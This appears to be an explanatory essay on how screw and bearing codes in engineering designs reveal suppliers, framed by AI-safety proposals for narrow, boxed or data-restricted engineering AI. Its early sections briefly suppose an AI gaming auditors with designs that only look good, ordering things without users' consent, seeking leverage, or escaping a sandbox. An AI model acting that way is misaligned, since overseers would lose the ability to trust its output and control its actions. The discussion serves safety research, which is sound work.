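# What standard parts, stock sizes and catalog numbers in engineering designs reveal about suppliers

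## Why the parts in a design might matter for AI safety

An engineering design is the set of drawings, computer models and lists that someone can use to build an object. Most of a typical machine consists of products that factories or merchants already sell. The designer draws the housing and the bracket, but refers to existing products for the screws, bearings, motors and raw metal.

Many of these references are to standard parts. A standard part has dimensions and properties set by a published standard, so several makers can supply interchangeable copies. In "M5 screw", for example, M stands for the metric thread and 5 for a nominal diameter of five millimetres, and an M5 screw from one factory will fit an M5 nut from another. The code that identifies a standard part, such as M5 or 6205 (a common ball bearing), is its designation. A stock size is a dimension in which mills and merchants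 routinely make and keep sheet, bar, tube or beam. A designer who needs a steel bracket roughly three millimetres thick will draw it at 3 mm rather than 3.27 mm because merchants stock 3 mm sheet. Codes such as W18×35 identify the stock sizes of American steel beams. A catalog number is a code that one maker or distributor assigns to an item it sells. Suppose a distributor lists its M5 screws as AB-1047. Another distributor will list the same screws under a different number.

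Part codes are relevant to AI safety because some researchers would like to build an AI that knows a great deal about engineering and very little about people. Real designs include parts lists, so an AI trained on those designs is also trained on the lists. If the lists contain enough information about who makes what, the AI may learn how industry is organized as well as how machines work.

### An engineer that does not model people

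Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, named one version of the idea STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from those fields, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a network computes internally) to check that its computation stays within those subjects. A system without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking the people who use it.

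Hubinger refers to an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, *Thoughts on Human Models*, for the longer argument. They use "human model" to mean, roughly, anything an AI learns that captures human preferences or other aspects of how people think and behave. An accurate predictor of which proposals people will approve is a clear case. In their main example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and before anyone builds it, the planners run the AI on made-up cities and check the results. The designs look good. If the AI has no model of human judgement, this is decent evidence that the designs are good, because the AI had no way to aim for designs that merely look good to people. If it does model the planners, it may have found a network that the planners will approve even though it is miserable to ride. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this in terms of mutual information, where the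 audit is less independent the more information it shares with the output. They compare the problem to a pupil studying past exam papers instead of the subject.

Leaving out human models does not fully solve this problem. Planners who reject odd designs and then debug the system until it stops producing them are also selecting for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because it comes from outside the system's own search and acts less often.

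They also worry about ordinary bugs. If a bug makes a system pursue the opposite of its goal, the system does less damage when the goal was about puzzles than when it was about what people want. OpenAI had a harmless case of this while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2. A coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural. The model still wrote fluent English, but of the kind that human raters had been told to rate lowest.

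The rest of the case against modelling people concerns manipulation, threats from outsiders against whatever the system values, and the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person can itself suffer. Nearly all of this is about psychology, so extending it to knowledge of suppliers needs a separate argument. The best one is probably that suppliers are organisations of people, and that knowing about them is useful for acting in the world. A system trying to get something built without its users' consent would benefit from knowing where to order it, and one seeking leverage would benefit from knowing which products depend on single-source parts, which only one maker supplies. This concern is real but much weaker than the one about human models, because knowledge of suppliers wouldn't teach a system how to manipulate an auditor.

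Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that even abstract tasks reveal a little about their origins, and that a collection of puzzles contains information about the people who designed them. A parts list presumably reveals more than a puzzle does.

STEM AI has problems unrelated to parts. Hubinger expects that, in the limit of training, the best-performing STEM models would have goals at odds with ours, so the scheme's safety depends on stopping such models from arising in practice. Keeping the model's thoughts inside the sandbox isn't quite enough, because it could build another model that thinks about things outside. Hubinger suggests either preventing the network from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or making sure that any such search ignores the longer-term consequences of its output. STEM AI could bring enormous benefits in areas like protein folding or nanotechnology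 without any knowledge of people. But it can't help align later AI systems with human wishes, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans at all. It might also give the world powerful technology that makes other, less safe AI easier to build.

STEM AI restricts what a system knows, but a system can also be restricted in what it does. A design-only AI outputs designs and leaves buying, building and all other action to people. Whoever turns the design into an object, including buying the parts, is the implementer. The two restrictions are separate, since a design-only AI might know every supplier in Europe and a STEM AI might in principle run a milling machine. They fit together well because an AI that never places an order has less need to know where orders go. The AI could also be limited to writing functional specifications, which describe what a part must do and fit without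 naming a standard part, a maker or a catalog number.

Very narrow engineering models already exist. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a language model of 37.5 million parameters that analyzes Timoshenko beams (a standard theory of how beams bend and shear) and is deliberately incompetent at everything else. Its perplexity is 1.08, which means it usually predicts the next token with near certainty. Its training data come from physics-based simulation rather than human-written text, so they contain only what the simulation's author puts in. Beam depths drawn at random would reveal nothing about what steel mills sell, but depths taken from a table of W-shapes may bring in the whole American beam catalog. Mini-Enedina is also far from an AI that could design a gearbox, and real drawings become harder to avoid as the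 range of useful work widens.

### The octopus universe

The researcher who writes under the name davidad has proposed a strict standard for how clean training data must be. Davidad claims that developers can keep a task-specific AI from learning particular facts about, say, human psychology or virology if they meet two conditions. First, they give the training process only inputs that would be just as likely in an alternate universe where the builders of AI were "octopus minds made of organosilicon where atoms obey the Bohr model". Second, they run the training in a simple sandbox that has error-correcting memory and no clock, network access or randomness. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a December 2022 post by Noosphere89, adopted this standard.

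The universe is deliberately different from ours in most of the ways that might matter. Its engineers have different bodies and minds, and their chemistry is based on compounds of carbon and silicon. Their atoms follow Niels Bohr's 1913 model, with electrons on fixed orbits, which quantum mechanics has since replaced. The sandbox matters because a computation that runs the same way every time is, in effect, a mathematical function, and the same function could be running in any number of universes. An AI inside the sandbox can narrow down which universe it is in only from its inputs and what follows from them.

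Davidad gives two examples. The first, self-play in the board game Go, passes because the rules are short, the system produces its own games, and nothing in them depends on who is watching. Davidad suggests this may be one reason people feel that even an arbitrarily strong Go program would not kill them. The second is a simulator of Newtonian physics filled with semi-rigid objects of randomly generated shapes, which davidad says has more potential risk than Go in return for more engineering use. Because the shapes are random, an AI could learn from the simulator how solid things push, jam, tip and hold together without ever seeing an object that a person had designed.

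An M5 screw fails the test. An input x passes if P(x | here), its probability in our world, equals P(x | there), its probability in the octopus world. If they differ, the base-2 logarithm of their ratio is the number of bits of evidence x gives for one world over the other. Suppose that octopus screws, measured to a tenth of a millimetre, are equally likely to have any of the 200 diameters from 1.0 to 20.9 mm, and that one in ten screws in human designs is an M5. A reading of 5.0 mm is then twenty times as likely here as there, which gives log2(20), or about 4.3 bits. Both figures are made up, but the reading is almost certainly more likely in our world. The millimetre itself comes from a French survey of the size of the Earth, divided by powers of ten, probably because people have ten fingers.

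Forty M5 screws in one drawing supply less than forty times 4.3 bits, because a designer who has chosen M5 tends to keep using it. But a million drawings by thousands of designers would supply plenty of information.

Some features of the screw might also appear in another universe. A helical ridge that turns rotation into clamping force is useful wherever there are solids to clamp. Commenters on davidad's post about computer arithmetic debated a similar point. Binary numbers seem natural enough that alien engineers might well use them too, but the exact layout of our floating-point format reflects many small decisions, each of which reveals a few bits of information about us. Likewise, the 5 perhaps reveals more about where the screw came from than the thread does.

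Nearly everything useful fails davidad's test, so we shouldn't make too much of a failure. One reader of *Thoughts on Human Models* similarly objected that any practical vocabulary is implicitly human, and that only quantum field theory might be an exception. The reply in that discussion, which seems right, was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, so a notion of human-independence that only fundamental physics satisfies is the wrong one to use. An M5 screw reveals that somebody uses round numbers of millimetres, but that doesn't settle whether it reveals anything dangerous.

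### The penalty for not knowing the factories

Noosphere89's post went further than davidad had. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* predicts that, with careful data and a good sandbox, an AI given no data on virology has zero probability of learning it, and that this protection doesn't reduce performance. Commenters discussed the performance claim, and one compared a team whose AI understands people, their technology, their economy and their language with a team whose AI knows none of these. The first team's AI can do many tasks that the second team's can't, so in that sense the restriction does reduce performance.

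Noosphere89 replied that human technology, like Go, seemed reasonably safe for an AI to know, and that the human economy might be acceptable too, but that politics and social life should be kept out. The commenter pointed out that this contradicts the criterion, because an octopus economy would differ from ours. The chemical industry would look different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, and so would the clothing industry if we lived underwater.

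The commenter's example most relevant to parts was asking an AI for a faster computer chip. The AI would need to know in great detail how current chip factories work, which other tools and technologies are within easy reach, how compilers work, and what would count as a working chip. Somebody would have to explain that last requirement in ordinary language, probably over several rounds of discussion. A really general AI would also design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for the permits. The commenter guessed that "a few extremely narrow slices at best" of all this would be the same under other laws of physics.

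Noosphere89 answered that this might be a big concern, but that it was still worth testing how much one can get done with a boxed AI. Noosphere89 was right to give up the "no penalty" claim almost entirely. But the chip example involves several kinds of knowledge, and a design-only AI would need some more than others. The implementer would buy the land and negotiate with suppliers. Knowing what a lithography machine can do requires physics and familiarity with the state of the art. Between these is a lot of mundane knowledge about which screws, sheets and chips one can order. An engineer without it designs things that nobody can build at a sensible price, and a drawing that uses standard parts and stock sizes contains much of it.

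### Convention, availability and source

The dispute gets clearer if one separates what a part reference may carry into convention, availability and source.

Convention here means the sizes people usually use. Someone who reads a thousand drawings and finds many M4, M5 and M6 screws but none of 5.3 mm has learned a habit of human engineers in general, not something about a particular firm.

Availability is whether anyone sells the part. Convention is evidence for availability, since designers mostly ask for things they can get. That inference is safe for something as common as an M5 screw, but much less safe for rarer parts. Standards list sizes that hardly anyone stocks, and a ten-year-old design may contain a correct code for a motor that is no longer made. Availability also varies by place, so a size that every merchant stocks in Germany may be a special order in Ohio.

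A part's source is whoever sells it. The designation M5 intentionally doesn't specify a source, so that buyers can choose between sellers. AB-1047 is one distributor's catalog number, so it identifies the source, at least to a reader who knows whose number it is.

Source is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose that before reading the reference there are N possible suppliers, and that k of them remain afterwards. The supplier information in the reference is

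log2(N/k) bits.

Each bit of information about a part's supplier halves the number of possible suppliers. If there are 64, a designation that all of them can fill carries log2(64/64) = 0 bits, one that only eight can fill carries 3 bits, and one that only a single firm can fill carries 6.

The formula assumes that every supplier was equally likely to begin with, which is never quite true. If one firm sells half of all the screws in question, a reference that leads to that firm gives a buyer less than the 6 bits above, because the buyer might have guessed it anyway. In general, a reference gives log2(1/p) bits, where p is the combined market share of the suppliers that remain possible after reading it. That is 1 bit for the firm with half the market and about 10 for a firm with a thousandth of it. When all shares are equal, p is k/N and the result matches the simple formula. Actual market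 shares are often hard to get, and the simple formula is good enough to distinguish references that reveal nothing, a little or everything about the supplier.

The answer also depends on whether N counts factories or distributors, because a catalog number may identify the distributor exactly without narrowing down which factory made the part.

Supplier information is also a different quantity from the bits in the octopus calculation. The M5 screw gave about 4.3 bits of information about which universe its designer lived in, but it may give none about which firm made it. A design can therefore fail davidad's criterion badly and still reveal almost nothing about industry. This removes most of the worry about conventions in design data, at least for anyone concerned about suppliers rather than humanity in general.

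### A code without its table

The figure of six bits for AB-1047 is right only for a reader who has the distributor's catalog, or who has at least seen the number next to the distributor's name. To anyone else, it is just a few letters and digits. Similarly, a library shelfmark identifies a book only if you know which library it came from. The catalog number is a key for looking up an entry in an availability table, which lists the sizes or parts each producer makes. A design can contain many of these keys without containing any of the table.

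So log2(N/k) is a property of a code and a table together. An AI might learn from old drawings to write AB-1047 wherever a bracket needs an M5 screw, and the implementer, who has the catalog, could order the part within a minute. The AI would have used a source reference correctly while knowing nothing about the source. If the table stays out of the training data, this arrangement is attractive for a design-only AI and reduces its performance only slightly.

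The distinction between part numbers and the catalog information they refer to has practical value only for an AI system whose developers control its training data. General-purpose language models learn from large scrapes of the web, where sellers publish their catalogs so that people will find them, so these models already have the part numbers and much of the information they refer to. Some work suggests that developers can control what a model knows by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether removing documents with proxy knowledge of biological threats produces a language model that durably lacks that knowledge, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that this kind of filtering has significantly reduced what models know about such topics.

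The same review reports that language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data. A model might learn about catalog numbers this way. If AB-1047 often appears beside the words "M5 screw", the model learns what the item is, which fills one column of the table. If codes beginning with AB often appear together, it can learn that they belong to one seller without learning the seller's name. If those codes appear mostly in drawings from firms in Ohio, that is a clue to where the seller does business. A single drawing with "AB" spelled out in its parts list would supply the seller's name for every AB code in the collection.

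## A metric screw

"ISO 4762 M5×30 8.8" is a complete order for a small steel screw. A designer in Osaka could put this on a drawing, and a buyer in Leeds could get the right screw from a merchant who had never seen the drawing. Each field refers to a table in a published standard.

### Reading the code

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes a separate standard for each common type of screw. ISO 4762 covers hexagon socket head cap screws, which have a cylindrical head with a six-sided hole for an L-shaped key. The M5 thread also determines the size of the head. *Hexagon socket head cap screws* (2004) limits a plain M5 head to 8.5 mm wide and 5 mm high, and specifies a socket for a 4 mm key.

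The code omits the pitch, the distance from one thread ridge to the next. The reference sheet *metric bolt strength* explains that an omitted pitch means the coarse one, which is 0.8 mm for M5. ISO (1998) includes no other M5 pitch in the threads it recommends for general use, though an M8 thread can be coarse (1.25 mm) or fine (1 mm).

The 30 is the length in millimetres from the underside of the head to the tip. On a countersunk screw, whose head sinks into the work, the length includes the head. ISO's *Fasteners* (2012) sets these rules and allows a 30 mm screw of this grade to measure from 29.58 to 30.42 mm. About 22 mm of an M5×30 is threaded, and at least 4 mm of the rest is plain shank.

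The last field, 8.8, is the property class, which describes the steel's strength. *Technical Supply Conditions for Threaded Steel Fasteners* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2002) reproduces ISO's rules for it. The first figure is a hundredth of the nominal tensile strength, the stress at which the steel breaks, so 8 means 800 newtons per square millimetre, or 800 MPa. The second figure is ten times the ratio of yield stress to tensile strength. The yield stress, at which the steel starts to stretch permanently, is therefore 80% of 800 MPa, or 640 MPa.

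To turn these stresses into loads, one multiplies by the area of steel that carries the load. The thread cuts into the 5 mm cylinder, and the usual formula for what remains gives

π/4 × (5 − 0.94 × 0.8)² ≈ 14.2 mm².

The screw therefore stretches permanently at about 9,100 newtons and breaks at about 11,300, roughly the weight of a small car.

The standards leave some choices to the factory. A maker of 8.8 screws can use plain carbon steel or add boron, manganese or chromium, as long as the steel is quenched and tempered and passes the tests. The maker can also round or chamfer the top edge of the head, so screws from two factories may look slightly different and still match the code.

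### Renard's ropes

Screws come in 5, 6 and 8 mm but seldom in 7, and hardly ever in 5.3. Much of the reasoning behind such gaps comes from a French army engineer's work on airships. ISO's *Guide to the use of preferred numbers* (1973) describes how Captain Charles Renard, between 1877 and 1879, wanted a range of cotton ropes that a factory could make in advance, before anyone knew which installation would need them. He graded the ropes by mass per metre and required every fifth step to multiply the mass by ten. If each step multiplies it by q, then

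q⁵ = 10, so q = 10^(1/5) ≈ 1.585.

Starting from 10, this gives 15.85, 25.12, 39.81, 63.10 and 100. Renard rounded the series to 10, 16, 25, 40, 63 and 100, now called R5. The Metric Maven's *Preferred Numbers and the "Preferred Measurement System"* repeats a popular account that he replaced 425 sizes of rope with 17.

The advantage is that the waste stays proportional. Someone who needs a rope of a certain weight takes the next size up, which is never more than about 60% too heavy, whether the rope is thin or thick. Equal steps would be much too coarse at the small end and needlessly fine at the large end.

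Taking the square root of a series' ratio gives a finer series. The R10 series has ten steps to each factor of ten, so its ratio is 10^(1/10), or about 1.259. The seventh step above 1 is 10^(7/10) = 5.012, which rounds to 5. German and French standards bodies drafted rules for these preferred numbers in 1920 and 1921, and ISO adopted them after the Second World War.

ISO sorts thread diameters into first and second choices, and the first choices follow R10 closely at small sizes:

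| R10 preferred number | 4 | 5 | 6.3 | 8 | 10 | 12.5 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 31.5 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice thread (mm) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 36 and 42 | 48 |

Rounding 6.3 to 6 changes the value by more than the roughly 1% rounding already in the preferred numbers. ISO's *Guide to the choice of series of preferred numbers* (1973) permits "more rounded values" under certain conditions. The second choices, such as 7, 14, 18 and 22 mm, fall in some of the gaps between the first choices and are close to terms of R20, the next finer series.

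The load a screw can carry depends on its cross-sectional area, which grows with the square of its diameter. Squaring the R10 ratio gives the R5 ratio, so each step up in diameter multiplies that load by about 1.6 on average, the same factor as between Renard's ropes.

Above 20 mm the sizes no longer match R10, and the first choices from 24 to 48 mm rise in steps of 6 mm. These sizes look like they were kept from an older metric series. The smaller ones may have been too, since anyone might choose 5, 6, 8 and 10 without having heard of Renard. Their agreement with R10 shows that they are well spaced, but it doesn't prove that a committee derived them from R10.

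Lengths follow a different pattern, with the preferred ones rising in steps of 5 mm from 20 to 70 mm, then 10 mm up to 160 mm and 20 mm after that. This is probably because a screw has to match the thickness of whatever it goes through, and being 5 mm too long is about as awkward on a long screw as on a short one. ISO brackets 28 and 32 mm as lengths to avoid if possible. ISO's *Nominal lengths for bolts, screws and studs* (1968), which France and the United States opposed, listed the metric lengths beside comparable inch ones, with 200 mm next to 8 inches (203.2 mm).

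### Physics, arithmetic and history

Some of what the code specifies would be true of screws anywhere. A thicker screw of the same steel holds more, and steel stretches before it breaks. Physics also limits the pitch, since friction stops a tightened screw from unwinding only if the thread is shallow enough. But these limits allow a wide range of pitches. The M5 thread climbs at about 3 degrees, and dry steel would normally hold at twice that. *ISO metric screw thread*, an encyclopedia article, lists another series of metric threads in which the 5 mm screw has a pitch of 0.9 mm. Either pitch works, but a nut made for one won't run properly on the other.

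Anyone who has to cover a wide range with few sizes has an arithmetic reason to keep a constant ratio between them. The number ten matters less than one might expect. Three steps of R10 multiply a size by 10^(3/10), or 1.995, so the series nearly doubles every three steps. Engineers who counted in eights could divide each factor of eight into nine steps and get a ratio of 1.260, compared with 1.259 from Renard's method. The octopus engineers in davidad's thought experiment might well space their screws almost exactly as we do, though their sizes would differ from ours because they wouldn't measure in millimetres.

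The angle of the thread is mostly a result of history. *Thread history and measurement* recounts that in 1841 Joseph Whitworth collected sample screws from many British workshops and used them to propose an angle of 55 degrees and a fixed number of threads per inch for each diameter. In Pennsylvania, William Sellers proposed a rival system in 1864 with an angle of 60 degrees. The first metric threads used other angles. Fastenerdata's *History of the screw* describes a Swiss thread of 1876 for clock screws, with an angle of 47.5 degrees, and a German one of 1894, with an angle of 53 degrees and 8 minutes. According to an old manual, Project Runeberg's *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook*, a congress in Zurich in October 1898 based the international metric standard on Sellers's thread, and metric screws have kept that American profile since.

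All of these angles held machines together, so an AI could not work out 60 degrees from mechanics alone. It would have to learn the angle from human designs or standards. The same is true of the 0.8 mm pitch, the 24 mm thread where R10 has 25, and the number 4762. These details reflect old committee decisions and don't help anyone find a factory.

### Who could fill the order

If 64 firms make socket head cap screws to the ISO standard, any of them could supply an M5×30 in class 8.8, so the designation carries 0 bits of information about the supplier.

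The screw's designation carries slightly more than zero bits of information about its supplier if the initial pool includes every maker of threaded fasteners. It excludes firms that make only nuts or wood screws. Class 8.8 also excludes firms without access to a heat-treatment furnace, which they wouldn't need for a weaker class such as 4.8. If half the pool remained, the designation would carry one bit. An M5×32 would probably carry a little more than an M5×30, because fewer firms are likely to make a length that ISO advises against. Any information about the supplier therefore comes from how demanding or unusual the part is.

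Changing the standard's number makes little difference. Many drawings call for DIN 912, an older German standard for the same kind of screw. Würth's *Hexagon Socket Head Cap Screw ISO 4762/DIN 912, steel 8.8, plain* is a distributor's page for an M5 screw sold under both numbers, with a note that the ISO standard replaces the German one. Cromwell, a British distributor, likewise lists a range of M5 screws as conforming to both. "DIN 912" on a drawing may be a clue to the designer's age or country, but it leaves the buyer with much the same choice of makers. (Würth's page also gives its own article number, which does point to a seller.)

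Unlike a metric screw, a proprietary fastener may have no official standard that sets its dimensions. PEM is a brand of Penn Engineering, best known for nuts and studs that grip thin sheet metal when pressed into it. A Dowty washer, or bonded seal, combines a metal ring with a rubber one to stop leaks around a bolt. Users of Onshape, a browser-based computer-aided design (CAD) program, asked for both in its library of ready-made parts. In the forum thread *Standard content component requests*, a staff member replied that Onshape could not guarantee the accuracy of such parts without an official standard. A user might design around one vendor's dimensions, order from another, and discover the mismatch only after the parts had been made. Penn Engineering's public data sheets helped somewhat, but the company left out certain dimensions to protect its intellectual property.

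Onshape has since added a long list of PEM products under their trade names. The same library includes self-clinching nuts to an American aerospace standard, NASM 45938. A designer who needs a thread in a thin panel can cite the standard, which several firms may be able to meet, or a trade name, which identifies one firm. If 64 firms make such nuts, the trade name gives 6 bits of information about the supplier. Two drawings of almost the same panel could differ by that much because the designers picked the nut from different menus.

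### The library and the shop

The designation is also imperfect evidence of what is on sale. In *Standard Content and Improvements Needed*, the Onshape user brucebartlett reported not finding a 270 mm bolt in Onshape's library for a project. ISO's list of lengths skips from 260 to 280 mm, so a library that follows the list has no 270 mm bolt.

Another user in that discussion wanted a countersunk M3 screw 6 mm long, which seemed like an ordinary part, but the library didn't have it. The user then checked McMaster-Carr, a large American distributor, and found that most of its metric fasteners met DIN specifications rather than ISO ones. An AI that learned about screws from this library would know ISO's tables well but would be somewhat wrong about which screws an American engineer can get quickly.

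When someone asked for a type of slotted screw in sizes below 1.6 mm, Onshape's staff answered that the current ISO standard starts at 1.6 mm. They said smaller ones might follow a withdrawn standard, and the company wanted to keep people from designing with hardware they might not be able to buy. A standard CAD library thus contains some judgements about supply, but it doesn't name a supplier for an M5 screw.

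Many engineers don't want to think about standards. One participant wrote that most of the time they neither knew nor cared which standard applied, and just wanted "an M5x30mm Socket Head Screw" with a choice of grade. That shorter reference reveals even less than the full code, but a merchant would probably still send the right screw.

### The mark on the head

The screw itself often identifies its maker. ISO requires socket head cap screws of class 8.8 and above, with a diameter of at least 5 mm, to carry a manufacturer's mark as well as the property class. Bossard's *Marking and mechanical properties of hex head fasteners* (2023), a distributor's guide, gives the same thresholds for the revised standard. An M5 screw in class 8.8 just meets both thresholds. An M4 screw from the same factory may have a blank head, though its package must carry the maker's identification.

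A mark such as "XYZ" is another code that has to be looked up in a table, and the United States government keeps one. Congress passed the Fastener Quality Act in 1990 after trouble with substandard bolts. Its original findings, which Congress later removed, included the claim that bad fasteners had reduced the combat readiness of American forces. The Industrial Fasteners Institute's *Manufacturer's Identification Mark Registration* (2010) explains that the Act requires fasteners made to a recognized standard to comply with that standard, so a mark is compulsory only where the standard calls for one. Many people wrongly believe that the Act itself requires marks on screws. ASTM A574, the American standard for inch-sized socket head cap screws, did not require a mark.

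If a standard does require a maker's mark, the manufacturer must record it with the Patent and Trademark Office before selling the screws. Under the current regulations, eCFR's *Recordal of Insignia*, the maker supplies a name and address and either registers a trademark or receives a code of letters and digits. The entry lasts five years unless the maker renews it, and anyone may inspect the records. The office also posts the register online as a free download, according to USPTO's *Fastener Insignia Register* (2019).

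The register has large gaps. The Act now covers only fasteners of 6 mm or more (U.S. Code, 2023), so it excludes an M5 screw, although an earlier text of the U.S. Code's *Definitions* started at 5 mm. The Act also exempts factories that run a recognized quality system such as ISO 9000. The Industrial Fasteners Institute wrote in 2010 that most plants making grade-marked steel fasteners had such a system, and so didn't have to register their marks anywhere. It advised them to register anyway, because people look for someone to sue after a failure, and a mark helps a maker show that a competitor made the broken bolt. The Institute sells directories for tracing marks, including a binder of registered manufacturers' marks.

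With the right directory, a mark could provide the full 6 bits missing from the drawing. But it may identify only a distributor, because under ISO's rules a distributor that puts its own mark on fasteners counts as the manufacturer.

The marks on screw heads seldom appear in design files. Brucebartlett complained that Onshape's screws had no head markings, because such markings had helped in spotting a bolt of the wrong grade while rotating a model on screen. The absence of marks helps a developer who wants to keep suppliers' identities out of training data, since software can recover an unlabelled screw's designation from its shape but can't recover a maker's mark that nobody modelled. Close-up photographs of real machines are riskier, because the letters on the screw heads may be legible.

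## A ball bearing code

A ball bearing lets a shaft turn inside a fixed housing. One steel ring fits on the shaft, a larger one fits in the housing, and a row of balls rolls between them. For a shaft 25 mm thick, a designer might write "6205-2RS1/C3" in the parts list. Many firms can supply a 6205, just as many can supply an M5 screw, whose maker is marked on its head, if anywhere. But "2RS1" comes from the catalog of SKF, a Swedish company that leads the world market, so a reader may recognize the bearing's maker from the code on the drawing.

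### From 6205 to 25 × 52 × 15 mm

SKF (2011) explains the system in a maintenance handbook. The 6 stands for a single-row deep groove ball bearing, the most widely used type. After it come a digit for the width series and one for the diameter series. For this bearing they are 0 and 2, but makers leave out the 0. The last two digits are the bore code, and multiplying them by 5 gives the diameter of the hole in millimetres:

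05 × 5 = 25 mm.

The outside diameter of 52 mm and the width of 15 mm have to be looked up rather than calculated. They are in the tables of ISO 15, the general plan for radial bearings, which carry loads at right angles to the shaft. The current edition, which BSI, the British standards body, publishes as *Rolling bearings. Radial bearings. Boundary dimensions, general plan* (2017), specifies preferred outer dimensions for eight diameter series. Each bore comes with several outside diameters and widths. A 6005, a 6205 and a 6305 all fit a 25 mm shaft, but they measure 47, 52 and 62 mm across, and the larger ones carry more load. The same plan applies to different types of bearing, so a designer can often replace a ball bearing with a roller bearing without changing the housing.

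The German standard DIN 623-1 covers how to write down the sizes in ISO 15. *Bearing data*, from Schaeffler, the German company that owns the FAG brand, notes that many other countries also use the German designations. Japan's own standard, JIS B 1513, gives the same basic codes.

The bore rule has exceptions. Codes 00, 01, 02 and 03 mean 10, 12, 15 and 17 mm, so multiplying by 5 works only from 04 up. Below 10 mm, the code gives the bore directly, so a 623 has a 3 mm bore and a 6203 has a 17 mm bore. Bores of 22, 28 and 32 mm, and those of 500 mm or more, follow a slash, as in 62/22. A 6202/15.875 is a 6202 with a bore of five-eighths of an inch. *Bearing Designations*, from the Japanese maker NSK, adds that one series of roller bearings should logically be numbered 203 but is by custom numbered 213. An AI could infer the multiplication rule from a few examples, but it would have to memorize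 that this series is numbered 213.

### Seals and clearance

In SKF's system, 2RS1 means that the bearing has a steel-reinforced rubber seal on each side. These are contact seals, whose lips rub against the inner ring. They keep grease in and dirt out but add some friction.

C3 means the bearing has more internal clearance than normal. Clearance is the distance one ring can move relative to the other, and designers ask for extra because fitting the bearing reduces it. In Schaeffler's example, a 6008-C3 bearing with a 40 mm bore has a clearance of 15 to 33 micrometres when new. A tight fit on the shaft and in the housing reduces the clearance from 24 micrometres, the middle of that range, to 10. If the inner ring runs hotter than the outer one, it expands and reduces the clearance further.

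Manufacturers share the C3 suffix even though it comes at the end of the code. DIN 620-4 defines it, and the same clearance group is Group 3 in ISO 5753-1. No such standard defines the seal suffix. NSK explains that basic designations use ISO and Japanese definitions, while the codes after them may be unique to the manufacturer. A table in NSK Europe's *Bearing dimensions and designations* marks the bearing series and bore number as matching the Japanese standard, and the symbols for the seal and the cage (which keeps the balls apart) as NSK's own.

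### Four spellings

The codes below are for a 6205 bearing with contact seals on both sides and C3 clearance. They are based on SKF's handbook, NSK's *Bearing and Linear Reference Guide* and the *Numbering System Quick Reference Guide* (2022) from NTN, another Japanese maker.

| Maker | Base code | Two contact seals | Extra clearance | Full code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKF | 6205 | 2RS1 or 2RSH | C3 | 6205-2RS1/C3 |
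| Schaeffler (FAG) | 6205 | 2RSR | C3 | 6205-2RSR-C3 |
| NSK | 6205 | DDU | C3 | 6205DDUC3 |
| NTN | 6205 | LLU | C3 | 6205LLUC3 |

All four use the same base code and clearance but different seal suffixes. SKF also puts a slash before C3, while FAG uses a hyphen.

Two other brands in NSK's guide depart further from the pattern. Fafnir, which NSK lists with Timken, writes the base code as 205K, the seals as PP and the clearance as P. MRC writes 205S for the base and ZZ for two contact seals, but at NSK and NTN, ZZ means two metal shields, which don't touch the inner ring and keep out less dirt. Someone who read an MRC code with NTN's table would order the wrong bearing.

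### Translating between makers

NSK publishes its table so that customers can replace a competitor's bearing with an NSK one, and it considers the two interchangeable in most cases. SKF's *Super-precision bearings interchange* serves the same purpose for machine tool spindle bearings. The user reads the maker and the code off the side of the old bearing, looks up each symbol in that maker's row, and assembles an SKF code from the results. The user has to identify the maker first because a symbol like ZZ is ambiguous on its own.

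SKF's tables for angular contact bearings, which also take loads along the shaft, cover thirteen names. Twelve of them normally write a 20 mm bore as 04, and only SNFA writes 20. For seals, the tables list thirteen different codes, four of them FAG's, and only three of the codes appear under more than one name. If a designer were equally likely to have used any of the thirteen catalogs, a bore code of 04 would carry log2(13/12), or about 0.1 bits, about which one it was. The seal code 2RZ, which two makers share, would carry log2(13/2), or 2.7 bits. NSK's V1V would identify the catalog completely, for 3.7 bits. (The thirteen names belong to fewer than thirteen companies, since NTN's own guide includes SNR bearings.)

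SKF warns that a translated code doesn't get the buyer an identical bearing. ISO 15 fixes a bearing's overall dimensions but leaves the number and size of the balls to the maker. Coolen Bearings' *SKF 6205-2RSH/C3 bearings*, a seller's page, gives a load rating of 14.8 kilonewtons and a limiting speed of 8,500 revolutions per minute. For an equivalent FAG bearing, ABF Store lists 15.9 kilonewtons and 12,200 revolutions per minute, citing Schaeffler's catalog. Both bearings measure 25 × 52 × 15 mm. Their load ratings differ by only 7%, but under the usual formula for bearing life, the FAG bearing would run about 24% longer at the same load.

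Grease is harder to translate because the code often omits it. According to a June 2006 SKF brochure, a sealed bearing of this size has no suffix for its standard grease, and the American standard grease may be different. When makers specify the grease, they use their own abbreviations. NTN writes 2AS for Shell's Alvania 2, and NSK writes AS2 for the same product. Such a suffix also reveals a second supplier, the oil company that provides the grease.

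Converting a bearing code to another maker's can also lose the type of seal. *NTN Interchange Data A-1000*, a list on the distributor MI Bearings' site, gives "LLB or LLU" as the NTN equivalent of several competitors' suffixes for a double-sealed bearing. LLB is NTN's non-contact seal and LLU is its contact seal, so the buyer still has to find out which one the machine needs.

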